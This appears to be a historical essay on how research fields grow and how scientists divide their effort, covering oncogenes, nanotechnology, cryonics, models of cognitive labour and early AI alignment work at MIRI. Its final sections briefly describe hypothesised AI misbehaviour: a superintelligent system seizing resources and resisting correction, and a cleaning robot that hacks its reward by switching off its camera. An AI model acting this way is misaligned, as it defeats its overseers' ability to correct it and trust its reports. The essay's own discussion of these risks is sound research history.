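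Each group that joined made joining more attractive to the next. The National Cancer Institute, the main federal funder, had spent almost $1 billion on a programme based on the idea that viruses cause many human cancers. A review committee severely criticised the programme in 1974, and virologists needed a better reason for Congress to support them, which oncogenes provided. Vincent DeVita, the institute's director, said the discoveries justified the whole investment, and he found that members of Congress paid attention when he told them they carried cancer genes themselves. The claim suited him, but it also had some basis, since Scheffler and Aviles (2022), in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, likewise trace the theory to the institute's virus programmes.

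The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes the cancer institute, listed 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in funding in 1983 and 648 with $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may be relabelling, because the NIH only created the category in 1983. But its support for genetic manipulation in cancer research, which it had tracked for longer, rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987, roughly a sixfold increase after inflation.

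Students noticed which topics were getting funded. One switched his thesis from immunology to an oncogene after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." A senior scientist complained to Fujimura that new professors needed quick data to win their first grant, so they avoided the hardest problems and made small contributions to a crowded field. Fujimura writes that by 1984 people were joining the field mainly because so many others had.

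Even so, this was more than a fad. Bishop and Varmus won a Nobel Prize in 1989, and *What Causes Cancer* (Bishop, 2003) gave general readers a genetic account of the disease. Useful drugs took longer. American regulators approved trastuzumab in 1998 and imatinib in 2001. Trastuzumab blocks the protein from an oncogene that is overactive in some breast cancers, and imatinib blocks the product of another oncogene in a form of leukaemia. Both drugs have lengthened many patients' lives, but the single cure that some enthusiasts had hoped for never came.

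The work that the bandwagon displaced is harder to measure. DeVita expected no budget increases and said in 1983 that other work would have to be cut, such as chemotherapy research, which the institute had already cut by about 30% in six years. Much of that earlier cut must have come before the oncogene money, so the bandwagon can't have caused all of it. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York, shifted its emphasis from immunology to molecular biology. Immunology later led to a new class of drugs that release the immune system to attack tumours, which doctors have used against several cancers since 2011. These drugs might have come sooner if fewer people had moved to oncogenes, but immunologists also used the new DNA techniques.

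Fujimura shows why the move made sense for each person who made it. Her interviews can't show how much the techniques mattered compared with the grants or with the theory, which was a good one. She also says little about whether researchers chose well. *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science* criticises her later book on the subject for leaving out cancer patients and for describing how some research became a priority without taking a moral view of it.

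### Drexler and the Foresight Institute

K. Eric Drexler had a more ambitious goal than the oncogene researchers but lacked comparable techniques. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he worked for Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who designed space colonies. In 1981 Drexler published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* arguing that engineers could design proteins to act as tiny machines and use them to build better machines. He called the field nanotechnology and described it for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

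The central device in the book was the molecular assembler, which would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together in precise positions. Drexler thought assemblers could make almost anything without pollution and give people something close to immortality. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves would threaten life on Earth. He believed somebody would eventually build them, so he wanted society to prepare. McCray (2012), in *California Dreamin'*, calls people like Drexler "visioneers" because they combined a vision of a transformed society with detailed engineering studies of things nobody could yet make.

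In 1986 Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California. It did much of what Frickel and Gross think a scientific movement must do. It held a major conference at Stanford in 1989, and its meetings brought scientists together with Silicon Valley executives. John Walker of the software company Autodesk and Mitch Kapor of Lotus gave money, as did many ordinary programmers. By 1993 the institute was offering substantial prizes for experiments and theory, and some of the winners worked at universities.

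However, some of its most loyal supporters came from computing, although chemists would have to make assemblers work. Peterson thought programmers liked the idea of being able to "do with atoms what you can do with bits". When Drexler published *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical account of his proposals, American publishers named it the year's best book in computer science. Nobody could build the devices, so supporters modelled them on computers.

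Drexler did change at least one important career. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him started in nanotechnology. Smalley became a leading advocate of a national research programme and Drexler's best-known opponent.

### The argument over assemblers

In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley raised two objections to assemblers. He argued that a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that its "fingers" would be too fat to fit in the space because they would be made of atoms too. The fingers would also be sticky, since an atom might bond to one and not come off. Drexler answered in an open letter, which became the first of four letters in a *Chemical & Engineering News* debate, *Drexler and Smalley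 make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by Baum (2003).

Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells. The atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, so the assembler would not need to hold each atom separately.

Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that they work in water, so they can't build anything that is unstable in it. No living thing makes steel or a crystal of silicon. He argued that if Drexler's assembler relied on enzymes, it could make little except wood, flesh and bone, and if it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

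Drexler described a miniature factory that would work without water or enzymes, using computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices. In a liquid, molecules meet at random, and chemists have to rely on differences in how readily they react. A machine that holds the molecules in place would prevent most unwanted encounters, and Drexler calculated that with well-chosen molecules it could repeat a step millions of times a second with very few errors. As a first stage, he suggested molecular machines that assemble themselves in solution, which engineers could then use to build more capable ones.

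Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction. Many atoms near the join move at once, and they have to pass through a particular series of arrangements to give the right product. An enzyme can guide them through it because it surrounds the molecules with many other atoms in suitable places, but an arm that only moves and turns a whole molecule can't. Smalley had seen no convincing argument that an arm could reliably carry out more than a "very, very short list" of reactions.

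Drexler was right about the fingers, because Smalley's original objection did not apply to his proposal. The length of the list was a better question, but they could not settle it by exchanging letters. Neither calculations about a few well-chosen reactions nor the difficulty of others is enough to establish whether a whole factory would work. Smalley argued badly when he took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as implicit agreement that the idea was impossible.

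Both also cared about the answer for reasons unrelated to chemistry. Smalley feared that talk of runaway machines would turn the public against nanotechnology, and in his last letter he accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". Drexler thought that false reassurance would lead to a backlash and leave the United States unprepared for a powerful technology. He asked for an independent scientific review, which was sensible because both men had a stake in the outcome.

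Some of Drexler's supporters took comfort in the lack of a refutation. The New Atlantis (2004) said that no one had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology in the dozen years since he had set it out rigorously, but this is weak evidence that a machine nobody has built would work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003) that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to overcome disease and combat poverty, but no general-purpose assembler exists yet.

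### Where the nanotechnology money went

By the time of the debate, the government had already chosen a different kind of nanotechnology. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and McCray says that the scientists and officials who planned it largely ignored Drexler's contributions. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for a funder of AI safety research, Muehlhauser (2017) says that most of what people now call nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science. Scientists in these fields could propose experiments with instruments they already had. The scanning tunnelling microscope, for example, produces images of individual atoms on a surface, and in 1990 two IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name in xenon atoms.

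Drexler may have helped other people win this money. The New Atlantis, which was sympathetic to him, said that politicians who supported nanotechnology thought they were investing in his vision. If so, his movement made the subject popular and gave it a name, but had little influence over which problems scientists then studied.

Muehlhauser suggests that the advocates of assemblers made matters worse for themselves by courting the public before doing much technical work and by dismissing the chemists whose help they needed. He is very unsure how much this mattered, and accepts that doubts about feasibility may fully explain the field's slow growth. The order of events is also less clear than he implies. Drexler published in a leading scientific journal five years before his popular book, although his full technical account came six years after it.

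### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

Muehlhauser makes the same criticism of cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. The neighbouring scientists in this case were cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things. They went further than the planners of the nanotechnology programme by adopting a formal rule. The Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995) allowed the board, by a two-thirds vote, to refuse membership to or expel anyone who engaged in or promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation".

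The rule took effect in September 1982, after most of the members who voted supported it. The fullest account is by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, who warns readers that he is one of the "generals" in the conflict. Darwin (1991) says in *Cold War* that relations were friendlier in the 1960s, when some cryobiologists advised cryonicists or accepted their money for research.

Cryobiologists had good scientific reasons to doubt cryonics, since freezing damages tissue and nobody knew how to revive a person afterward. But they were also protecting their own standing. In 1986 Peter Mazur, a board member, wrote to the society's lawyer that an association with "body-freezers" would harm a legitimate field of science and the careers of the people in it. He also objected that cryonicists charged clients for an approach with no scientific validity.

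A year earlier, the board had voted ten to none, with one abstention, against publishing two research summaries by cryonicists because it would be "detrimental to the Society". Darwin says that the work, on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, had nothing to do with cryonics, and that the society's president and treasurer had defended it. Meanwhile, by his account, at least two prominent cryobiologists who were privately cryonicists were gaining influence in the society. If he is right, cryobiologists would accept good research from a cryonicist as long as they did not know, or did not have to admit, who had done it.

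The society removed the rule in December 2017, but in 2018 it still described cryonics as "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

### Two expectations for other fields

Cancer was as serious a problem in 1970 as in 1985, but molecular biologists took it up in large numbers only when they had techniques they could use. Drexler's supporters thought the stakes of molecular manufacturing were enormous, but a chemist who agreed with them had no obvious experiment to run. If these cases are typical, teachable techniques attract more researchers to a problem than its importance alone would.

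This expectation could be wrong. If it is right, recruits should arrive soon after the manuals, shared tools and short projects appear, and they should favour the approach that has these over approaches that their advocates consider equally important. If all the approaches grow together when people become more worried about the problem, the toolkit probably matters less. Funding makes the test harder because funders also like doable projects. Interpretability researchers later developed a toolkit, so the same comparison is possible in AI alignment.

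The other expectation is that a community's standing with outside scientists depends on results they can check for themselves. Money, members and press coverage should help much less, and may even cause resentment. Drexler can be compared with the chemist Ned Seeman, who began trying to build structures out of DNA in the early 1980s. Few others joined him until the early 2000s, when researchers had good enough tools to make and examine the structures. His goal was more modest than Drexler's, which may partly explain why they joined, but other chemists could also repeat what he had done. Cryonicists can't offer the equivalent, because the result that would vindicate them lies in the distant future. The rejected dog experiments are a partial exception, because other scientists could have checked them and the board still refused to publish them.

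## Models of how researchers divide their effort, 1990–2019

Most of the scientists who took up oncogenes in the early 1980s had good reasons to, but cancer research may not have gained from having so many of them. If everyone works on the approach they correctly judge most promising, nobody is left to try the second-best one, which might succeed where the first fails. Philosophers have used simple mathematical models to work out when it is a mistake for everyone to choose the same approach, and what might lead researchers to avoid it.

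### Kitcher's model

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), imagined a community of chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs of it or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays, and they still have not found the structure.

Kitcher thought real communities had sometimes done better because a few people were stubborn, even if some of those people were being unreasonable. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists went on developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. Kitcher thought science had also benefited from the last chemists to defend phlogiston, a substance that burning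 materials supposedly released, although they were wrong.

In Kitcher's model, *N* researchers choose between two approaches. If *n* of them work on the first, it succeeds with probability *p*₁(*n*), and the second succeeds with probability *p*₂(*N* − *n*). The community wants to maximise the chance that at least one approach works. If the two successes are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), one minus the chance that both fail. Kitcher instead assumed that the two approaches could not both succeed, which simplifies the algebra, and said that the general case leads to similar conclusions.

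Suppose there are 100 researchers, and the chances of success are

*p*₁(*n*) = 0.5(1 − e^(−0.05*n*)) and *p*₂(*m*) = 0.3(1 − e^(−0.05*m*)),

where *m* is the number of people on the second approach. However many people join, the first approach never has more than a 50% chance of working and the second never more than 30%. Each new person also adds less than the one before.

| People on first / second approach | Chance that the first works | Chance that the second works | At least one works, if independent | At least one works, if the second works only when the first does | At least one works, if each approach needs all 100 people to reach its full potential |
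|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

If the approaches are independent, moving 40 people to the worse one raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.61. This barely hurts the first approach, because the remaining 60 people bring it to 95% of its potential. The 40 people on the second approach provide a 26% chance of success in the cases where the first fails. The exact split isn't very important, since any split from 50/50 to 70/30 gives a chance of at least 0.60.

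Kitcher found that when returns diminish in this way and only one approach can succeed, as he assumed, splitting the community is best whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two upper limits and *k* measures how quickly an approach responds to extra people. In the example, the left side is 0.51 and the right side is 5, so it would still be best to assign some researchers to the second approach even if it were far less promising.

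This argument depends on the approaches failing for different reasons. In the fifth column of the table, the second approach works only when the first does, so moving people to it adds nothing to the chance that at least one works. Toxicologists had this problem with their battery of four tests. A milder overlap does less damage. If there is a 30% chance that a shared false assumption dooms both approaches, and each still has the same overall chance as before, the 60/40 split gives 0.56.

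The last column uses Kitcher's other kind of return, in which progress is slow until an approach has a critical mass of people. If each approach needs all 100 researchers to reach its full potential, a 60/40 split leaves both short of people, and the chance of success falls to 0.40. So whether a community should divide its researchers among approaches depends on facts about the research that its members may not know.

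### Rewards for being first

Kitcher also asked what would happen if the chemists cared only about winning a prize. He assumed that everyone on a successful approach has an equal chance of the prize. Each researcher's chance of winning is then the approach's chance of success divided by the number of people on it, so crowding makes an approach less attractive. In the example above, prize-seekers would stop switching approaches when 66 were on the first and 34 on the second. The community's chance of success would be 0.61, almost exactly the best it can do. A community of selfish researchers would therefore be more likely to succeed than one of high-minded researchers who all chose the approach most likely to be right.

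Researchers can also get stuck on one approach. Suppose each approach needs 40 people to reach its full potential, and all 100 researchers are on the first. A 60/40 split would raise the community's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.65, but a researcher who moved alone would make almost no progress, and her chance of the prize would drop to about a ninth of what it was. At least eleven people would have to move together for the move to benefit them. Kitcher suggested that powerful laboratory heads could solve this by taking their students with them, and that "devotion to political causes" might sometimes help. A values-driven community is well suited to solving this problem because its members can agree to move together, but they could just as easily agree to move to an approach that already has too many people.

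Science has a real reward of this kind, the priority rule, which gives most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defends the rule as a way to allocate effort among research programmes. Finding a molecule's structure a second time adds little, so it makes sense to reward mainly the first success. The rule also discourages researchers from joining a programme that many others are already pursuing.

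Strevens compared this with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards each scientist according to how much she adds to her project's chance of success. Nobody runs such a scheme, but someone who wants the problem solved makes the same calculation, even without the reward, when she asks where one more person would help most. Many effective altruists try to choose their work this way.

To divide their effort well, scientists need to know what everyone else is doing. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 scientists who followed Marge and chose between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people to succeed. When the scientists could all see one another's choices, they divided themselves well. When each could see only half as far, most chose the easier project, and at less than about 30% of the original distance,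 nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who see only a few colleagues behave as if the community were small, and in a small community everyone should choose the easier project. A movement that keeps track of who is working on what could reduce this problem.

The priority rule might also still leave far too many people on one programme, a possibility Strevens himself considered in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). The reward for coming first is also less extreme than in the models. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* studies races between teams of structural biologists working on the same problem. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), Hill and Stein examined more than 1,600 races and found that the losing teams' papers received 21% fewer citations over five years but were only 2.6% less likely to be published. If second place brings nearly as much credit as first,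 crowding deters researchers from a topic less than Strevens's argument requires.

The priority rule may be worse for error correction than for problem selection. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Kitcher and Strevens assume a first result will hold up, even though the rule discourages people from repeating experiments to check. A community that cares whether the result is true might pay for replications that ambitious scientists avoid, although Navaie's small sample of alignment papers contained no sign of this.

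### Zollman's network model

Muldoon and Weisberg's scientists did better when they knew what others were working on. It is less obvious that they should always know what others have found. Zollman (2007) explored this question with a model that two economists, Bala and Goyal, had devised. One way to picture it is as a group of doctors choosing between an old drug and a new one:

1. The doctors know that the old drug works 50% of the time. The new one actually works 50.1% of the time, but all they know is that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
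2. Each doctor begins with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. If it is above one half, she prescribes the new drug, and otherwise the old one.
3. In each round, every doctor treats 1,000 patients with the drug she prefers and counts how many recover.
4. She shares her count with the doctors she is connected to. They all then revise their confidence by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence.
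5. The rounds continue until all the doctors have chosen the old drug, or all are almost certain that the new one is better.

The old drug's success rate is already known, so only patients on the new drug provide information. If the new drug is better but every doctor goes back to the old one, nobody will discover the mistake. This can easily happen because the evidence is noisy. Among 1,000 patients on the new drug, a doctor can expect about 501 recoveries if it is better and 499 if it is worse, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 16.

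Zollman compared small groups of doctors with different patterns of connection. In a complete network everyone sees everyone's results, and in a cycle each doctor sees only those of two neighbours. Doctors in complete networks agreed faster but settled on the worse drug more often. An unlucky run of results with the new drug could lead everyone in a complete network to abandon it. In a cycle only a few doctors saw the misleading results, so others kept using the new drug long enough to show that it was better.

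Zollman believed this ordering held for any settings of the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor tested many more settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that the cycle's advantage was often too small to detect. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the advantage was less than 2% when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained less from the cycle. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs, the complete network chose correctly 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%, but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20.

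Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse, so Zollman was right that limited communication can help, but mainly when a small group with little data is choosing between options that are hard to tell apart. Even then, they think there are better remedies than hiding good data, such as demanding more evidence before settling a question or having some researchers keep testing an option that looks worse. Zollman had found in 2010 that groups whose agents start with strong opinions also keep testing both options for longer. A community needs that disagreement to end eventually, but when the agents were both stubborn and poorly connected, they went on disagreeing indefinitely.

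Alignment resembles the difficult case in some ways. It began as a small field, it is hard to tell which approaches reduce the risk, and many of its researchers read the same forums, so a striking result can reach most of them within days. But unlike the agents in the model, they do not run thousands of identical trials or learn after each round whether an approach has worked. The model gives a reason to look for premature agreement in alignment, but it can't show that any has occurred.

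### What happens when a star scientist dies

Premature agreement is hard to observe directly, but economists have studied a related question, whether a field's leading figures keep other people out. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), examined what happened to areas of biomedical research after a prominent scientist in them died. They identified 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

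The economists used a search algorithm to find other papers on the same subject as each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. The algorithm relied on subject keywords and on words in titles and abstracts, so it did not favour the star's friends or people who cited the star. This gave 3,076 narrow subfields. For comparison, the economists built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. Each of these papers appeared in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper, had a similar number of authors and citations, and had a senior author within five years of the dead star's age.

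After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield relative to the comparison group, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Most of the additional papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1% most cited for their year rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers did not clearly change. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but they used more recent ideas and cited less of its existing work.

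Few of the stars could have deliberately excluded outsiders, since only three of the 452 had recently served on government grant panels and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The increase also tended to be smaller where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or received more of the subfield's funding. This evidence is weaker, because not all the differences were statistically significant.

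The study by Azoulay and colleagues is good evidence that leading scientists affect who works on a problem, but it is less clear that their fields would be better off without them. Citations measure influence, and a widely cited paper can be wrong. The newcomers did not publish more overall, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that the pattern may differ outside the life sciences, and that gatekeeping may help a new field by letting people build on shared methods. The point about gatekeeping is relevant to later complaints that interpretability researchers deferred too much to leading figures.

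### Shared funders, shared values and deadlines

In these models, individuals decide what to work on. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science also shape the result. If one funder pays for most of a small field, its judgement may matter more than any researcher's. Such a funder could deliberately support a 60/40 split that researchers would not reach on their own. Kitcher imagined a ruler who assigns scientists to projects and always recognises the better theory, but a real funder can be wrong about which approach is better, and its mistake could affect the whole field.

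Kitcher's researchers agree about how promising each approach is, and they are right. In a close community with shared values, people may agree because they have read the same essays and trust the same colleagues, so they may all be wrong in the same way. Suppose the hundred researchers favour the worse approach, which has at most a 30% chance of success, over one that could reach 50%. Their chance of success is 30% if they all work on the favourite, but 59% if 60 of them work on it and 40 work on the other. A community has more reason to divide its effort when it is unsure of its own judgement, provided the approaches do not all rest on the same assumption.

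A short deadline can instead favour putting everyone on one approach. Suppose the original figures describe what the hundred researchers could achieve in ten years, and that progress depends on the number of people multiplied by the time they have. If they have only one year, putting everyone on the first approach gives a 20% chance of success, compared with 18% for the 60/40 split. Neither approach gets close to its full potential in that time, so moving people away from the better one loses more than the second approach adds. In this example, moving anyone helps only if the researchers have more than about 1.7 years. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have more reason to concentrate on one approach than people who expect it later. If they are wrong about the date, they may put too many people on one approach even if they have correctly judged how promising each one is.

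## The first alignment agenda, set outside machine learning, 2000–2024

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the first organisation to work on AI alignment, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first they wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. When Yudkowsky looked into how to make such a system safe, he decided that he had been completely wrong. The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, turned to alignment around 2003, according to its own history. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date the change to 2005.

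From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly tried to build a community. It co-hosted the Singularity Summit, a conference, and Yudkowsky wrote the long series of essays around which the LessWrong forum grew. The conference and the forum gave the movement places to meet recruits, which is one of Frickel and Gross's conditions for success. A small group of private donors, led by the investor Peter Thiel, provided the money. People who feared advanced AI also helped to finance DeepMind, one of the first companies that set out to build it. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to two of its founders, and Thiel became its first investor.

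In 2013 the institute changed its name to MIRI and moved to technical research. It was still small, spending $1.65 million in 2015. Campos and Schiff report a common criticism that only a minority of the people at MIRI and at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford had a background in technical AI research.

### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained MIRI's plan in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so they expected a superintelligent system to have a reason to take resources from people and to resist correction. They thought testing could not rule this out, because such a system might find plans its designers had never imagined. Even simple programs find unexpected solutions. In a 2002 experiment, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator,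 and it produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a theory of good reasoning before anyone built the system. They compared their aim to the early history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how one could play perfectly in principle, by searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. The tree is far too big to search in full, but programmers needed the idea of it before they could judge whether a shortcut was any good. MIRI hoped to provide a similar theory for general intelligence.

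Soares and Fallenstein also set four requirements for a problem. It had to be one that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were working on, and that people could not safely leave to an AI system. Solving it also had to help with alignment in particular, since work that made AI more capable in general might make matters worse. The second requirement resembles Strevens's Marge scheme, because it favors problems where one more researcher would add most. It led them to leave out program verification, which they considered crucial but which already had a thriving community. As with other undone science, though, experts may have had good reasons to leave a neglected topic alone.

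### Uncertainty about mathematics

One of the problems that passed these tests was logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could work out in principle but hasn't. For example, nobody has calculated the digit of pi in position 10^100, so a sensible person would give a probability of about 10% that it is a 5.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If A logically implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The definition of pi is certain and implies what the digit is, so the statement must have probability 1 if true and 0 if false. An agent that obeyed the theory perfectly would have to know the answer to every calculation before doing it.

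Nate Soares, who was running MIRI by 2016, described what he wanted from a better theory in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. Soares (2016) had two main requirements:

1. The agent should learn from patterns. If about a tenth of the digits it has seen are 5s, it should give a distant digit about a 10% chance of being a 5.
2. The agent should respect the logical connections it knows about. If two statements can't both be true, for example, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1.

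It is hard to learn from patterns and respect logic at the same time. Suppose the agent knows that a certain program will print "yes" only if the distant digit is a 5, and that similar programs have printed "yes" 30% of the time. An agent that only learned from patterns might give the digit a 10% chance of being a 5 and the program a 30% chance of printing "yes". Those probabilities contradict each other, because a "yes" would guarantee a 5. An agent that only respected logic would avoid the contradiction, but it would have no reason to choose 10% over any other number.

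In 2016 MIRI's researchers wrote one paper on each requirement and found that the simplest methods for meeting each did not work together. Later that year they found a more general method, which they called logical induction. None of this was practical, and Soares did not intend it to be, because he wanted an account of ideal reasoning that engineers could later approximate, as they already do with ordinary probability theory.

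The same gap affects decisions. Suppose two copies of a program play a game for money. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays $1 more. But the copies run the same code on the same information, so they will make the same choice. The only possible results are therefore $2 each or $1 each. To see that it should cooperate, the program has to compare what would happen if its code produced "cooperate" with what would happen if its code produced "defect". One of these is logically impossible, since the code can give only one answer. MIRI thought that making sense of the comparison required a theory of logical uncertainty.

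A further problem arises when an AI system redesigns itself. A cautious program might accept a new version only after proving that it is safe. If the new version also acts on proofs, the old one has to trust whatever the new one will prove. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't fully justify trusting even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. One critic expected real AI systems to avoid this problem by relying mostly on rules of thumb. Soares replied that rules of thumb probably won't work well if the ideal they approximate doesn't work.

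### Lessons from other movements

While MIRI's researchers worked on these problems, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, was reading about how new fields win acceptance. In his 2014 interview with Scott Frickel, he asked who might use research on scientific movements to solve practical problems. Frickel described the theory as something like an unfinished recipe for collective action, and said its most obvious users were academics who wanted to change their field's direction. He added that climate change deniers had understood the value of organising before climate scientists did.

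By 2017 Muehlhauser was working for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a large funder in the effective altruism community. There he wrote the studies of young fields such as cryonics and nanotechnology. He chose the cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in 2016. The main lesson was that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, often work.

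Muehlhauser studied the case of bioethics most closely. He estimates that private donors and other early funders spent $10–20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984. He thinks the funders were lucky, because doctors had neglected the subject and left it open to outsiders. He also notes that people still disagree about whether bioethics made medicine better.

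In another case, funders corrected a mistake. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation, which funded the conservative legal movement in the United States. He argued that the movement's law firms depended too much on business, should organise by issue instead of by region, and should compete for ideas in the universities. Other foundations read the report, and by the 1990s they had moved their money to groups that worked as he had recommended. It helped that Horowitz was on their side and that they could act without anyone else's consent. They changed their tactics but not their beliefs about the law. Most of Muehlhauser's lessons are likewise about tactics.

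### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether MIRI was working on the right problems and how good its work was. MIRI submitted five recent results, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. One was about self-reference and four were about logical uncertainty, including the then unpublished work on logical induction.

Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers on each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned anonymous reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed logical induction, which MIRI presented to them in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the agenda mattered.

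The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. An exception was the paper on self-reference, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done. Together, the results seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed society within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

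MIRI had written down beforehand how it expected outside reviewers to respond. For one of the papers on logical uncertainty, Soares gave a 60% chance to a lukewarm review, and 20% each to a good and a bad one. He said he would be quite surprised if anyone called another paper's result incorrect. An outside reviewer did find gaps in the proof, and MIRI posted clarifications. But MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they did not have time for the long discussions needed to see the point. Yudkowsky added that useful ideas would look so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Both claims may have been true, but they also meant that poor reviews gave MIRI little reason to change its mind.

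Soares traced most of the disagreement to two questions. The first was how hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human system without a theory of how it reasons, and he thought it would be very hard. The second was whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first, and he was more hopeful about this than the advisers were. The reviewers could check MIRI's proofs, but a mathematical proof could not settle either question.

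Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Even so, MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy said it funded MIRI at all because it was unsure of its own judgement, few others worked on alignment, MIRI had described the problem early and in detail, and MIRI was committed to effective altruism. But it thought that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers dismiss the subject or avoid it for fear of association.

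A year later Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The money was for general support, so MIRI could decide whether to spend it on the research that the reviewers had criticised.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The four advisers had an agenda of their own. In June 2016, three months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant, they and two colleagues published a list of safety problems for machine learning researchers. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated each one with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

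- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it can experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
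- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

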